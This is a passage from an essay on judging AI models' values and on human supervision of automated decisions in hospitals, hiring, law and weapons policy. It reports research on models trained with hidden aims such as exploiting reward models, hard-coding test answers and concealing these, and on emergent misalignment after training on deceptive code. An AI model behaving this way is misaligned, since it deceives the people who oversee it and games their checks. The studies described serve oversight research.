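This is good evidence that the models mostly behaved as Anthropic intended, and it covers many situations that nobody would have thought to test. But Huang and colleagues accept that conversations can't fully reveal the values behind them, and they define values as patterns in the answers, not properties of the model. If an answer sounded open, the labelling model could record "transparency" without any information about what the answer had left out. Using Claude to assess Claude may also bias the results, because a model trained to be helpful may identify helpfulness too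 readily. The method needs many real conversations, so nobody can use it to check a model before release.

### Several aims behind one record

When Claude supported a user who had expressed a value, it expressed the same value in 20.1% of cases. We can't tell from this percentage whether Claude was responding suitably to the person or being sycophantic, which means telling people what they want to hear. Huang and colleagues point out that either is possible.

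The same problem affects any record of good behaviour. A model's *aim*, in the sense that matters here, is whatever internal goal or rule explains what it does in new cases as well as old ones. If the hospital's model sorts patients into urgent and not urgent by the same thirty yes-or-no facts as before, a test on 10,000 of the 2³⁰ combinations leaves its answer open for all the rest. The number of rules that would pass the test perfectly is

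2^(2³⁰ − 10,000)

Most of these rules are absurd, and training tends to favour simpler ones. But more than one sensible rule may remain, such as "put the sickest first" and "put the people doctors usually admit first". *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* describes a network that detects cancer from non-medical information left in the images, much as the wolf classifier relied on snow. If every test image contained this information, the network could do as well as one that recognised tumours.

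More testing helps only if different aims would lead to different behaviour in the test. Suppose a language model that advises patients aims either at what they need (N) or at answers that reviewers approve of (A). After people observe its behaviour E, the odds between the two aims are

P(N | E) / P(A | E) = [P(N) / P(A)] × [P(E | N) / P(E | A)]

If reviewers usually approve of what patients need, a model with either aim would give the same good answers. The last ratio is then close to 1, so 10,000 good answers barely change the odds. A better test would use questions on which reviewers tend to prefer a wrong answer but the testers know the right one. A model that aimed at approval would do badly on these. But testers can write such questions only for aims they have thought of. A capable model may also recognise that it is being tested, which makes its answers weaker evidence of how it behaves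 elsewhere.

Testing is also poor at finding rare failures. If a model makes no serious mistakes in *n* independent cases, its true error rate is probably below about 3/*n*, because a higher rate would have produced at least one mistake more than 95% of the time. For 10,000 cases, that limit is 0.03%. A service that passed such a test and handles a million conversations a day could still make 300 serious mistakes daily, even if the test cases perfectly resembled real use.

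People have much the same problem judging one another's values. A surgeon who has treated her patients well for twenty years may care about them or only about her reputation. Her patients may not mind which as long as she keeps treating them well, but her motive matters once something changes, for instance if she could hide a mistake. Her colleagues can at least judge her motives from a lifetime's experience of what people tend to want, while nobody has comparable experience of a model released last month.

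### Looking inside

Interpretability research might distinguish aims that lead to the same behaviour. In March 2025 researchers at Anthropic published an attempt to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model, arrived at some of its answers. When it added 36 and 59, one part of the calculation estimated the rough size of the sum and another worked out that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, the model described carrying the one, as taught in school. Its explanation was wrong, and nobody could have discovered this by checking its sums. But the researchers said their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and adding two numbers is much simpler than treating someone fairly.

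Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find an aim deliberately trained into a model. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a program that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. Marks and colleagues taught a model about flaws in such programs and trained it to exploit some of them. It came to do whatever it believed a reward model would score highly, even if the user wouldn't want it. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing about this aim. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it.

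The result is encouraging, although it comes from only four teams and one model. The three successful teams could examine the model's weights and search its training data, while the fourth could only send it messages. This access seems to have helped, but the training data may have been as useful as the weights. A supplier would seldom give a hospital either one.

Such an exercise is hard to repeat, because the teams then know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, and used an AI agent as the investigator. The behaviours included subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Training had also made the models unlikely to admit to the behaviour. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an attempt succeeded if any of the agent's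 ten final guesses was right.

The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone. The best tool used a second language model to write many different texts, which the model under investigation then continued. This raised the success rate to 58.0% without looking inside the model. Tools that examined or altered the model's internal activity did less well. On the models that were easiest to investigate, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the most resistant models, the agent did three or four percentage points worse with them than with conversation alone.

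Looking inside did reveal some behaviours that the agent usually missed in conversation. One model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI, and the agent discovered this in only one of 16 attempts when it could only talk to the model. It succeeded in eight attempts when it could also use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features people can try to name. Some of the features concerned AI governance, so the agent asked the model about that topic. But the agent succeeded in 15 attempts with two of the tools that worked only from outside.

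The agent could also see the right evidence and fail to interpret it, because thinking of the right guess about a model's aim is much harder than checking one. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the test cases. The sparse autoencoder picked out features about programming contests, but the agent tended to ask general questions about puzzles and coding.

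These figures may underestimate what people can learn by looking inside, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a more capable agent might use the same tools better. But Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that their models may have been unusually easy to investigate. They deliberately trained each behaviour into the models, which can leave clearer traces than an aim that develops gradually. Their main results come from versions of a single model, Llama 3.3 70B.

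These models all had a hidden aim to find, but a hospital wouldn't know whether its own model had one. Suppose one model in ten has a hidden aim, and a search finds it 58% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance of a hidden aim falls from 10% to about 4.5%. That is a worthwhile improvement, but it falls short of proving that the model has good values.

### When training continues

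Even a conclusive check would apply only to the version of the model that people had checked, and a little further training can change a model's conduct widely. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security flaws and didn't tell the user. The new model also behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. When the researchers asked it a set of questions they had selected, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some, it recommended that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. The researchers called this effect *emergent misalignment*, and it was weaker on a broader set of questions.

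They also ran a comparison in which the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same kind of code but didn't become misaligned elsewhere. Apparently the model had generalized from the deceit in the original examples more than from the bad code.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, stress that the damage from narrow training is uneven, so a model may answer one question badly and another well. They tried several training schedules but found no strong example of one that taught the narrow task without the wider harm. They also found that a model's internal activity in response to a question before the narrow training could predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. Developers might be able to use this to find where a model is vulnerable before they change it.

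The damage may be fairly easy to repair. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore a misaligned model's good behaviour. They also found an internal feature, related to the way villains and other unpleasant characters talk, that was more active in the misaligned models. This is one of the better results from inspecting a model's internals, because it connects a broad change in behaviour to something researchers can measure. But the researchers already knew which models had gone wrong and could compare them with the originals.

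Emergent misalignment shows that training a model on one subject can change its conduct on others. A supplier that retrains a model every month therefore needs to check the model's values every month, including on matters the new training didn't cover. Emergent misalignment doesn't show that ordinary training does similar harm, since most developers don't train models to deceive people. Nor does it show that a model's values fade by themselves, since a model keeps whatever tendencies it has if nobody changes its weights.

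### Checking the product

Sometimes people can avoid these difficulties by checking what a system produces instead of the system itself. Mathematicians do this with Lean, a programming language in which they write definitions, statements and proofs as code. A central part of Lean, called the kernel, checks whether a proof establishes its statement. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (2026) explains that nobody needs to read a proof that passes. The kernel applies the same standard to every proof regardless of who wrote it or why, even if it came from a machine that nobody understands.

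In autumn 2026 OpenAI gave a committee of five physicists and mathematicians an AI-made proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists, meaning that its pure form is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, report that a computer could settle whether the proof was valid, but that it was harder to establish whether the theorem it proved was the one OpenAI had announced.

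The committee had to compare the definitions and statements in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics, as Douglas and colleagues had explained in an earlier statement. The theorem that OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier work on which the construction relied, a problem that no proof checker would have detected.

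It is easy to write a formal statement that differs from the intended one. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about mathematics in Lean, illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem. A careless version states that for all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3,

aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This statement is false, though it looks right, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as meaningful code, but would reject any attempted proof, so people would soon find the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous because it can have a valid proof, which people may think establishes more than it does.

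Checking a statement can take considerable work. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the theorems came with Lean code. According to the Xena post, the code for about 38 of these didn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. The company Axiom has produced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of a large branch of algebra. About 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the formal statement means, and the post's author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest definitions carefully. The proof checker can also have faults, and Lean has had at least one serious bug.

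Still, checking 5,600 lines is far easier than understanding the system that wrote the proof. The method works because people can separate the statement from the proof, agree on what the statement should mean, and have a computer check the proof.

### Values without an agreed definition

A hospital can use the same method for some of what it values. For example, it could require that a patient whose blood oxygen is below 85% always comes before one whose only injury is a sprained ankle. A short program could check every queue before the nurse saw it and reject any that broke this rule. The hospital would then know that the rule held, whatever the model's aims were. Rules like this are probably the best protection against mistakes that people can describe in advance.

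But no list of such rules defines fair treatment, and some plausible definitions of fairness conflict. Suppose the hospital sees 1,000 older patients, 200 of whom are in danger, and 1,000 younger patients, 100 of whom are in danger. It wants the model's flags to be equally trustworthy for both groups, with a precision of 0.6, and the model to be equally good at finding people in danger in both, with a recall of 0.9.

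Among the older patients, the model flags 180 of the 200 in danger. Its precision is 0.6, so it flags 300 people in total, and 120 of the 800 safe patients (15%) get a false alarm. Among the younger patients, it flags 90 of the 100 in danger and 150 people in total, so 60 of the 900 safe patients (less than 7%) get a false alarm. A safe older patient is therefore more than twice as likely as a safe younger one to have an unnecessary emergency examination. Unless the model made no mistakes, the hospital could equalize the false alarm rates only by giving up equal precision or equal recall. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved a general result of this kind in 2016, during a public argument about whether COMPAS was fair to Black defendants.

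A computer could easily check whether a model satisfied any one of these definitions, but it couldn't determine for the hospital which of them fairness requires.

Mathematicians have proved that several definitions of fairness are incompatible in ordinary circumstances, so anyone who adopts one has to decide that another matters less. Computation was different, because people did settle on a definition. Until the 1930s mathematicians had only an informal idea of what it meant to calculate something by following rules. Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others then proposed formal definitions that looked quite different but turned out to be equivalent, which was a strong reason to think they had captured the same idea.

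People could instead train a second model on examples of good and bad decisions and use it to evaluate the first. This takes little effort and may catch many obvious failures. But the second model would be opaque too, so people would still have to find out whether it had learned their values or only something that resembled them in the examples.

The remaining possibility is for people to judge the product themselves. A panel of nurses, doctors and former patients could look at fifty queues a month and say which ones seemed wrong. They wouldn't need a formal definition, just as a jury doesn't need one to recognise cruelty. But they would sometimes disagree, and unlike the Yang–Mills committee, they would have no stronger test to settle the matter. They could also approve each queue and miss a pattern across them, such as slightly longer waits for patients who speak little English, unless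 somebody had recorded patients' languages and compared their waiting times.

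## Does a human supervisor have control?

A panel that reviews fifty queues a month can correct a model's recurring mistakes, but too late to help a patient who is waiting now. Laws and company policies therefore often require someone to supervise an automated system while it runs, either by approving each decision or by watching and stepping in. This combines the machine's speed with a person's judgement only if supervisors notice the machine's mistakes, correct them and leave its good decisions alone. Long before machine learning became common, psychologists had reasons to doubt that people could do this.

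### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a process because they think the human operator is unreliable and inefficient, but they leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. They also expect the operator to check that the machine is working properly, although they installed it because it does the job better than a person.

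Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Managers sometimes make operators keep a log to hold their attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An alarm can alert operators to problems instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. A computer may also decide faster, and weigh more factors, than anyone can follow, in which case the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge argued that if the designers chose a computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, they have given the operator an impossible job.

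Taking over from an automated system is even harder than monitoring it. Operators who ran a plant by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Someone who has only been watching doesn't have that feel, and may have to act within seconds. Automatic controls can also hide a fault by compensating for it until they no longer can. The operator therefore tends to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, and needs more skill than normal after a long period with little practice.

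The crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 followed this pattern. Over the Atlantic at night, ice blocked the sensors that measured the plane's airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude with unreliable instruments. They put the plane into a stall, apparently never recognised it, and hit the sea a little over four minutes after the autopilot disconnected. All 228 people on board died.

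A nurse who had watched the ranking screen for five hours would be in a similar position if it went blank. She might have forty patients and not know which of them looked worse than an hour earlier. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training operators. But a hospital is more likely to cut that training as its model improves.

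### Automation bias

Supervisors also make mistakes when nothing is urgent. Psychologists who study automation bias distinguish errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine didn't point it out, from errors of commission, in which people follow the machine's advice although other evidence contradicts it. Linda Skitka and colleagues found both in a 1999 study in which people did a simulated flying task with or without an automated aid.

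Expertise helps human supervisors resist an automated system's mistakes, but not enough to give them reliable control. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

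Training people to use AI critically doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course that covered evaluating AI output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations available to half of the doctors. These doctors scored 73.3% for the quality of their reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The scores cover all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the fall in those cases was about twice as large.

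The doctors in the comparison group had correct advice, which presumably helped them, so the trial can't show that doctors with faulty advice did worse than they would have done alone. Another experiment suggests they might have. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, reports that 223 healthcare professionals in a simulated diagnostic study did significantly worse with incorrect AI advice than at their own baseline. The review also finds that people defer more when an output is harder to check, and that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Both problems make opaque systems harder to supervise.

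Supervisors can also pass on a system's biases. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 Americans recruited online to choose three of five job applicants to interview. Two applicants were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, and the researchers had checked that these four were about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes for each decision, first with no advice and then with recommendations from a simulated AI system.

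Without advice, or with balanced advice, participants showed no significant racial preference. When the system recommended only white applicants for a high-status job, about 90% of participants' selections were mostly white, and when it recommended only non-white applicants, about 90% were mostly non-white. Less biased advice had a smaller effect. For high-status jobs, when the system favoured white applicants 74% of the time, participants favoured them 75% of the time. Even participants who considered the advice poor largely followed it.

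Because the applicants were about equally good, participants never had to choose a much worse applicant to follow the advice. The experiment therefore doesn't show that they would have accepted a terrible applicant because a computer recommended one. But employers often discriminate between applicants who are about equally good, and a supervisor who sees one reasonable shortlist at a time has little chance of noticing the discrimination.

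Those participants weren't professional recruiters, but professionals may do no better. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues ran an experiment for the European Commission in which 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from AI. The advice came either from a system designed to be fair or from an ordinary one that discriminated, and people were equally likely to follow both. In presenting the study, EU Policy Lab (2025) reported that the fair system reduced gender bias but didn't eliminate it. The choice of system therefore affected the decisions, and the supervisors did little to correct for the discriminatory one.

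Some of the evidence is encouraging. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with AMIE, a medical language model. The cardiologists reported that 6.5% of its answers contained clinically significant hallucinations, meaning false statements presented as fact. They usually spotted these, and together with the model they made fewer errors overall. Because the 6.5% is self-reported, it may leave out mistakes they missed. The cardiologists also had advantages over the nurse. They knew the field, they could check the model's answers against the patient's test results, and the model corrected false statements when they questioned them.

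### When a supervisor adds errors

A supervisor who catches some of a system's mistakes can still make its results worse. Suppose the hospital's model ranks 1,000 patients and gets 20 of them (2%) wrong. With a few seconds per patient, the nurse catches 30% of the errors and wrongly overturns 3% of the 980 correct rankings. She removes 6 errors and adds about 29, which raises the total from 20 to about 43.

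In general, let *e* be the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors the supervisor catches and *f* the share of correct decisions she wrongly overturns. She reduces the number of errors only if

ec > (1 − e)f

This is the same as requiring that more than half of her overrides are right. With an error rate of 2%, she has to be more than 49 times as likely to overturn a wrong ranking as a correct one. In the example, she would add 29 errors even if she caught all 20 of the model's. But if the model got 20% of its rankings wrong, the same nurse would remove 60 errors and add 24. A supervisor who was very useful with the hospital's first model may therefore do harm once the supplier has improved it, even though she works exactly as before.

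In the mammogram experiment, the suggestions were right for 28 of the 40 later mammograms, or 70%. Combining the figures for correct and incorrect suggestions gives an overall accuracy of about 62% for the inexperienced radiologists and about 71% for the very experienced ones. So the inexperienced radiologists would have done better to copy every suggestion, while the very experienced ones gained about one percentage point by using their judgement. But Dratsch and colleagues chose the system's error rate, so we can't infer much about a real clinic from these totals.

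The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, but they aren't. If the six errors the nurse removes are on average more than five times as bad as the 29 she adds, she does more good than harm. This could easily be true if she rescues the man with the torn aorta and mostly errs by moving patients with sprained wrists up the queue. It is less likely if each patient she moves up pushes a sicker one down.

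The calculation also leaves out some of what a supervisor does. She may notice that the model has stopped working altogether, or listen to a patient who thinks it has made a mistake. But a hospital that relies on her to make the rankings more accurate should find out her values of *c* and *f*, and few rules require it to do so.

### Rules that assume supervision works

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. Some restrict decisions that a machine makes entirely alone. Others require that officials keep their discretion to depart from the machine's advice, or that their involvement be "meaningful". Green found little evidence that people can do what these policies expect. He also argued that the policies do harm by giving agencies an excuse to use faulty or controversial algorithms. An agency can point to the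 official who makes the final decision and avoid the question of whether it should use the algorithm.

Green proposes reversing the burden of proof. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision and show by experiment that people could oversee it effectively. The public or its representatives would then review this case before the agency went ahead. The process would be slow, and some agencies would probably give up on useful systems, but it treats supervision as a safety feature that has to be tested.

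Defenders of human oversight could reply that accuracy isn't its only purpose. A person who has lost a benefit can argue with an official but not with a score, even if the official makes as many mistakes as the machine. This is an important reason to keep people involved, but only if the official knows why the machine gave that score and has the power to change the result.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to score childcare benefit applications for the risk of error or fraud, and not having Dutch nationality could raise the score. Officials reviewed the highest-scoring applications by hand. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reported that these officials received no information about why an application had scored highly, so they had little to go on except that the model had flagged it.

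The authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often because of a missing signature or other small mistake. It demanded that they repay the whole benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Families lost their homes and some parents lost custody of their children. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The model was only part of the cause. The authority had started its harsh pursuit of fraud before 2013, and it read the law as requiring full repayment even for minor errors. The country's highest administrative court accepted this reading until 2019. A perfectly fair model would have spread the injustice more evenly without ending it. Better-informed reviewers would not have been enough either, because they also needed permission to treat a missing signature as a minor error that did not require full repayment.

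### Who takes the blame

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how a human supervisor, as the person closest to an automated system, can absorb the blame for its failure despite having had little control over it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the technology and the company behind it. It differs from a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly answer for the harm, because here others should take the blame or share it.

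One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. A light in the control room led the operators to believe the valve was closed, but it showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Many accounts of the accident still focused on the operators' mistakes.

In 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Its sensors detected her more than five seconds before the crash, but the software didn't identify her as a pedestrian, and Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. The company had also reduced the number of people in each car from two to one. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, who had been looking at her phone, but not Uber. In 2023 she pleaded guilty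 to endangerment and received three years' probation.

American accident investigators concluded that Vasquez could probably have avoided the crash if she had been paying attention, but they also criticised Uber for failing to guard against a predictable loss of attention. What Bainbridge wrote about watching a machine that almost never fails applied to Vasquez's job. It seems fair to hold her responsible for watching her phone, and Uber for designing a job that few people could do well for hours.

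An override button puts the nurse in a similar position. If the man with the torn aorta dies, an inquiry will find that she could have moved him up and didn't, even though someone else chose the training label years earlier in another building. If she expects more blame for a death than for a long queue, she may also move up everyone who worries her, which raises *f* and adds errors.

### What European law requires

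Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far to turn human oversight into law. It applies to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit, policing and public benefits. The Act also lists systems for ranking emergency patients, which would include the hospital's model. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The oversight required depends on the risk, the context and how much the system does by itself.

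The people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for signs that it is malfunctioning;
- stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls "automation bias";
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

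If a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other bodily features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The article is much better than a rule requiring only that a person be somewhere in the process. It requires that supervisors be able to interpret the model's output, which the Dutch officials would have had trouble doing because they couldn't tell why an application had a high score. But the article is mainly about what supervisors are able to do, and a provider could meet most of it on paper without measuring how many errors supervisors catch. The requirement to stay aware of automation bias looks particularly weak, because the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours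 of training in evaluating AI and still followed bad advice.

The rule doesn't apply yet. The EU had planned to apply its requirements for high-risk systems from 2 August 2026, but postponed them with a law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The law took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 for standalone systems, such as those for hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (Data Protection Report, 2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14.

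The delay gives Europe's standards bodies time to specify how providers can comply. They could require evidence from trials with real supervisors, which the article leaves open. Meanwhile, hospitals and employers will keep buying these systems for at least another year without having to meet the rule.

### Less supervision in stages

Supervision could also decrease as an AI system handles more cases. Suppose a state let an AI system prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a visit to a doctor. A physician would have to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, physicians would review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they would check a weekly sample.

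A physician would be in the loop for the first 100 patients. Later reviews could reveal a pattern of mistakes but would come too late to stop any one prescription. This schedule would be reckless for chemotherapy but reasonable for acne, especially if the AI could choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin. Most mistakes would then cause a rash or do nothing, and patients could stop using the treatment.

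These samples are small for finding rare harms. If physicians find no serious mistakes in 100 cases, the true rate is probably below 3%, and after 500 it is probably below 0.6%. These limits assume that physicians would notice every serious mistake, but a physician who sees the AI's prescription first may be inclined to agree with it. For some of the first 100 patients, the state could ask a physician to prescribe without seeing the AI's choice and then compare the two prescriptions. That would take more of the physicians' time but provide better evidence about whether to reduce their role.

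### The weapons talks

Governments have argued about human supervision of weapons for longer than almost any other kind of human supervision. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one can block an agreement. In September 2026 they agreed on a text defining lethal autonomous weapons systems. Arab News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) called this a first step towards talks on a possible treaty.

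States that wanted a treaty hoped to start negotiating it at a review conference in Geneva in November. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that a group of seven had asked for 25 days of negotiations and a draft in 2027. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair one of the conference's main committees, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution that Løvold cites as evidence of broad support for international controls.

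The conference ended early on Saturday 21 November with a weaker result. A group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument on these weapons, and states will decide whether to make it legally binding only when the draft is finished. The conference's Swiss president, Julien Thöni, told AFP that some countries had objected to the verb "negotiate" and settled for "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

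The United States preferred voluntary norms to a treaty. Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, and its objections to the rules of procedure forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Reuters (2026) also listed Israel among the opponents. But seven states had pressed for early negotiations: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They and most of the governments taking part held that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting in mind. The legal news service Jurist reports that the campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

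The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules (ICRC, 2026). It still wants such rules to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force, a phrase campaigners introduced in 2013. Thöni called the result a significant step after more than ten years of talks. Both reactions seem fair, because the experts now have a mandate and a deadline, but any member can still block a binding text in 2028. Some observers and former military officials told Reuters that states should be ready to consider a process outside the convention. That would avoid the veto, but a treaty without the main military powers wouldn't bind the countries most likely to build these weapons.

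Whatever its legal force, the text could leave the question of supervision open. United Nations guidance describes autonomous weapons as systems that identify, select and attack targets *without human intervention*. If the text used that test alone, a state could avoid it by having a soldier approve each target, even if he approved a hundred an hour and knew only what the computer showed him. He would be in the loop only in the sense that the participants who copied the simulated hiring system were. To prevent this, the experts would have to specify what the person must know, how much time he must have and what he must be able to refuse. This is roughly what Article 36 asked for at the start of the debate.

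### Designs that give a supervisor influence

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out principles for the supervisor's organisation as well as her screen. Under these principles, supervisors should know that they may override the system, and should train on cases in which it is known to be wrong. When they make a decision, they should see how confident the system is, what drove its output and where its limits lie. Overriding it shouldn't harm their careers, as it might if managers judged them by how many cases they processed.

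Supervisors can do better when they see how reliable a system's recommendations are as they review them. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors trained in using AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and deliberately put serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test, along with a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three language models from different families produced the scores. Doctors with these cues did 7.6 percentage points better, though with so few participants the true effect could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

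The cues showed the doctors where to look, which is more useful than telling them to be careful. But the doctors were relying on three additional opaque systems. If all three made the same mistake as ChatGPT, the light would be green, and the doctors would have even less reason to check.

The hospital could direct the nurse's attention in a similar way. Suppose the model flags the 100 rankings out of 1,000 in which it has the least confidence, and these contain 12 of its 20 errors. If the nurse checks only those, at the same rates as before, she removes between three and four errors and adds between two and three, so she now helps slightly. If the extra time lets her catch 60% of the errors and wrongly overturn only 1% of the correct rankings, she removes about seven and adds about one. But nobody checks the other eight errors, where the model's confidence was higher, and the ranking of the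 man whose wife drove him to hospital could be one of them.

Supervisors may also think more independently if they have to make their own decision before seeing the system's. In experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues in 2021, people relied less on wrong AI advice when the design made them think before accepting it, for instance by having them decide first. People also tended to like these designs least. A nurse couldn't decide first for every patient on a busy night, but she could for one in twenty. The hospital would then learn how often she and the model disagree and which of them is usually right.

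False rankings meant to keep her alert belong in training rather than in the real queue. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often for this purpose, because operators would stop trusting it. Using known errors in training also lets the hospital measure *c* and *f* without putting anyone at risk.

The time a supervisor has for each decision depends on how many decisions they have to watch. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a *span of control*, the number of workers a manager can supervise effectively, and ask how many AI agents an expert can oversee without becoming too tired or missing too much. The span depends on the task, and critical work needs a smaller one, which costs more. Firms have an incentive to stretch it, because one person watching fifty agents is cheaper than five people watching ten each. Bainbridge argued that if an operator has to check a computer's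 individual decisions, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed the operator can follow, even if this is less efficient. The hospital can control a learned model's speed much more easily than its method.

Tomašev and colleagues also borrow the term *authority gradient* from aviation, where it describes a gap in rank or experience so large that junior people don't speak up. A nurse three months into her job may hesitate to contradict a model that the hospital's senior doctors chose, even if her job description allows it. The hospital can reduce the gradient by having those doctors review overrides with the nurses and thank them for good ones, including some that turned out to be unnecessary.

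The power to stop a system is most useful when stopping is safe. A physician who refuses an acne prescription leaves the patient no worse off. Bainbridge recommended shutting a process down automatically where this is simple and cheap. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the process. Stopping is harder with the hospital's queue, because the patients are still waiting after someone switches the model off. Whoever has the authority to switch it off needs another way to rank forty people, and enough staff on the shift who have recently ranked patients without the model.

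## What happens to skill, sense of agency and meaning

A hospital that wants nurses who can still rank patients on their own needs to know how quickly people lose a skill they have stopped using, and whether newcomers acquire it at all. Simondon, Stiegler and Vallor argued that people lose a great deal when machines do their work, but they offered few measurements. Researchers have since tried to measure several losses: skill, meaning what a person can do without help; the sense of agency; interest in a task; the feeling that its product is one's own; and the belief that it is worth doing. These losses don't always occur together, so evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

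### Doctors who used detection software

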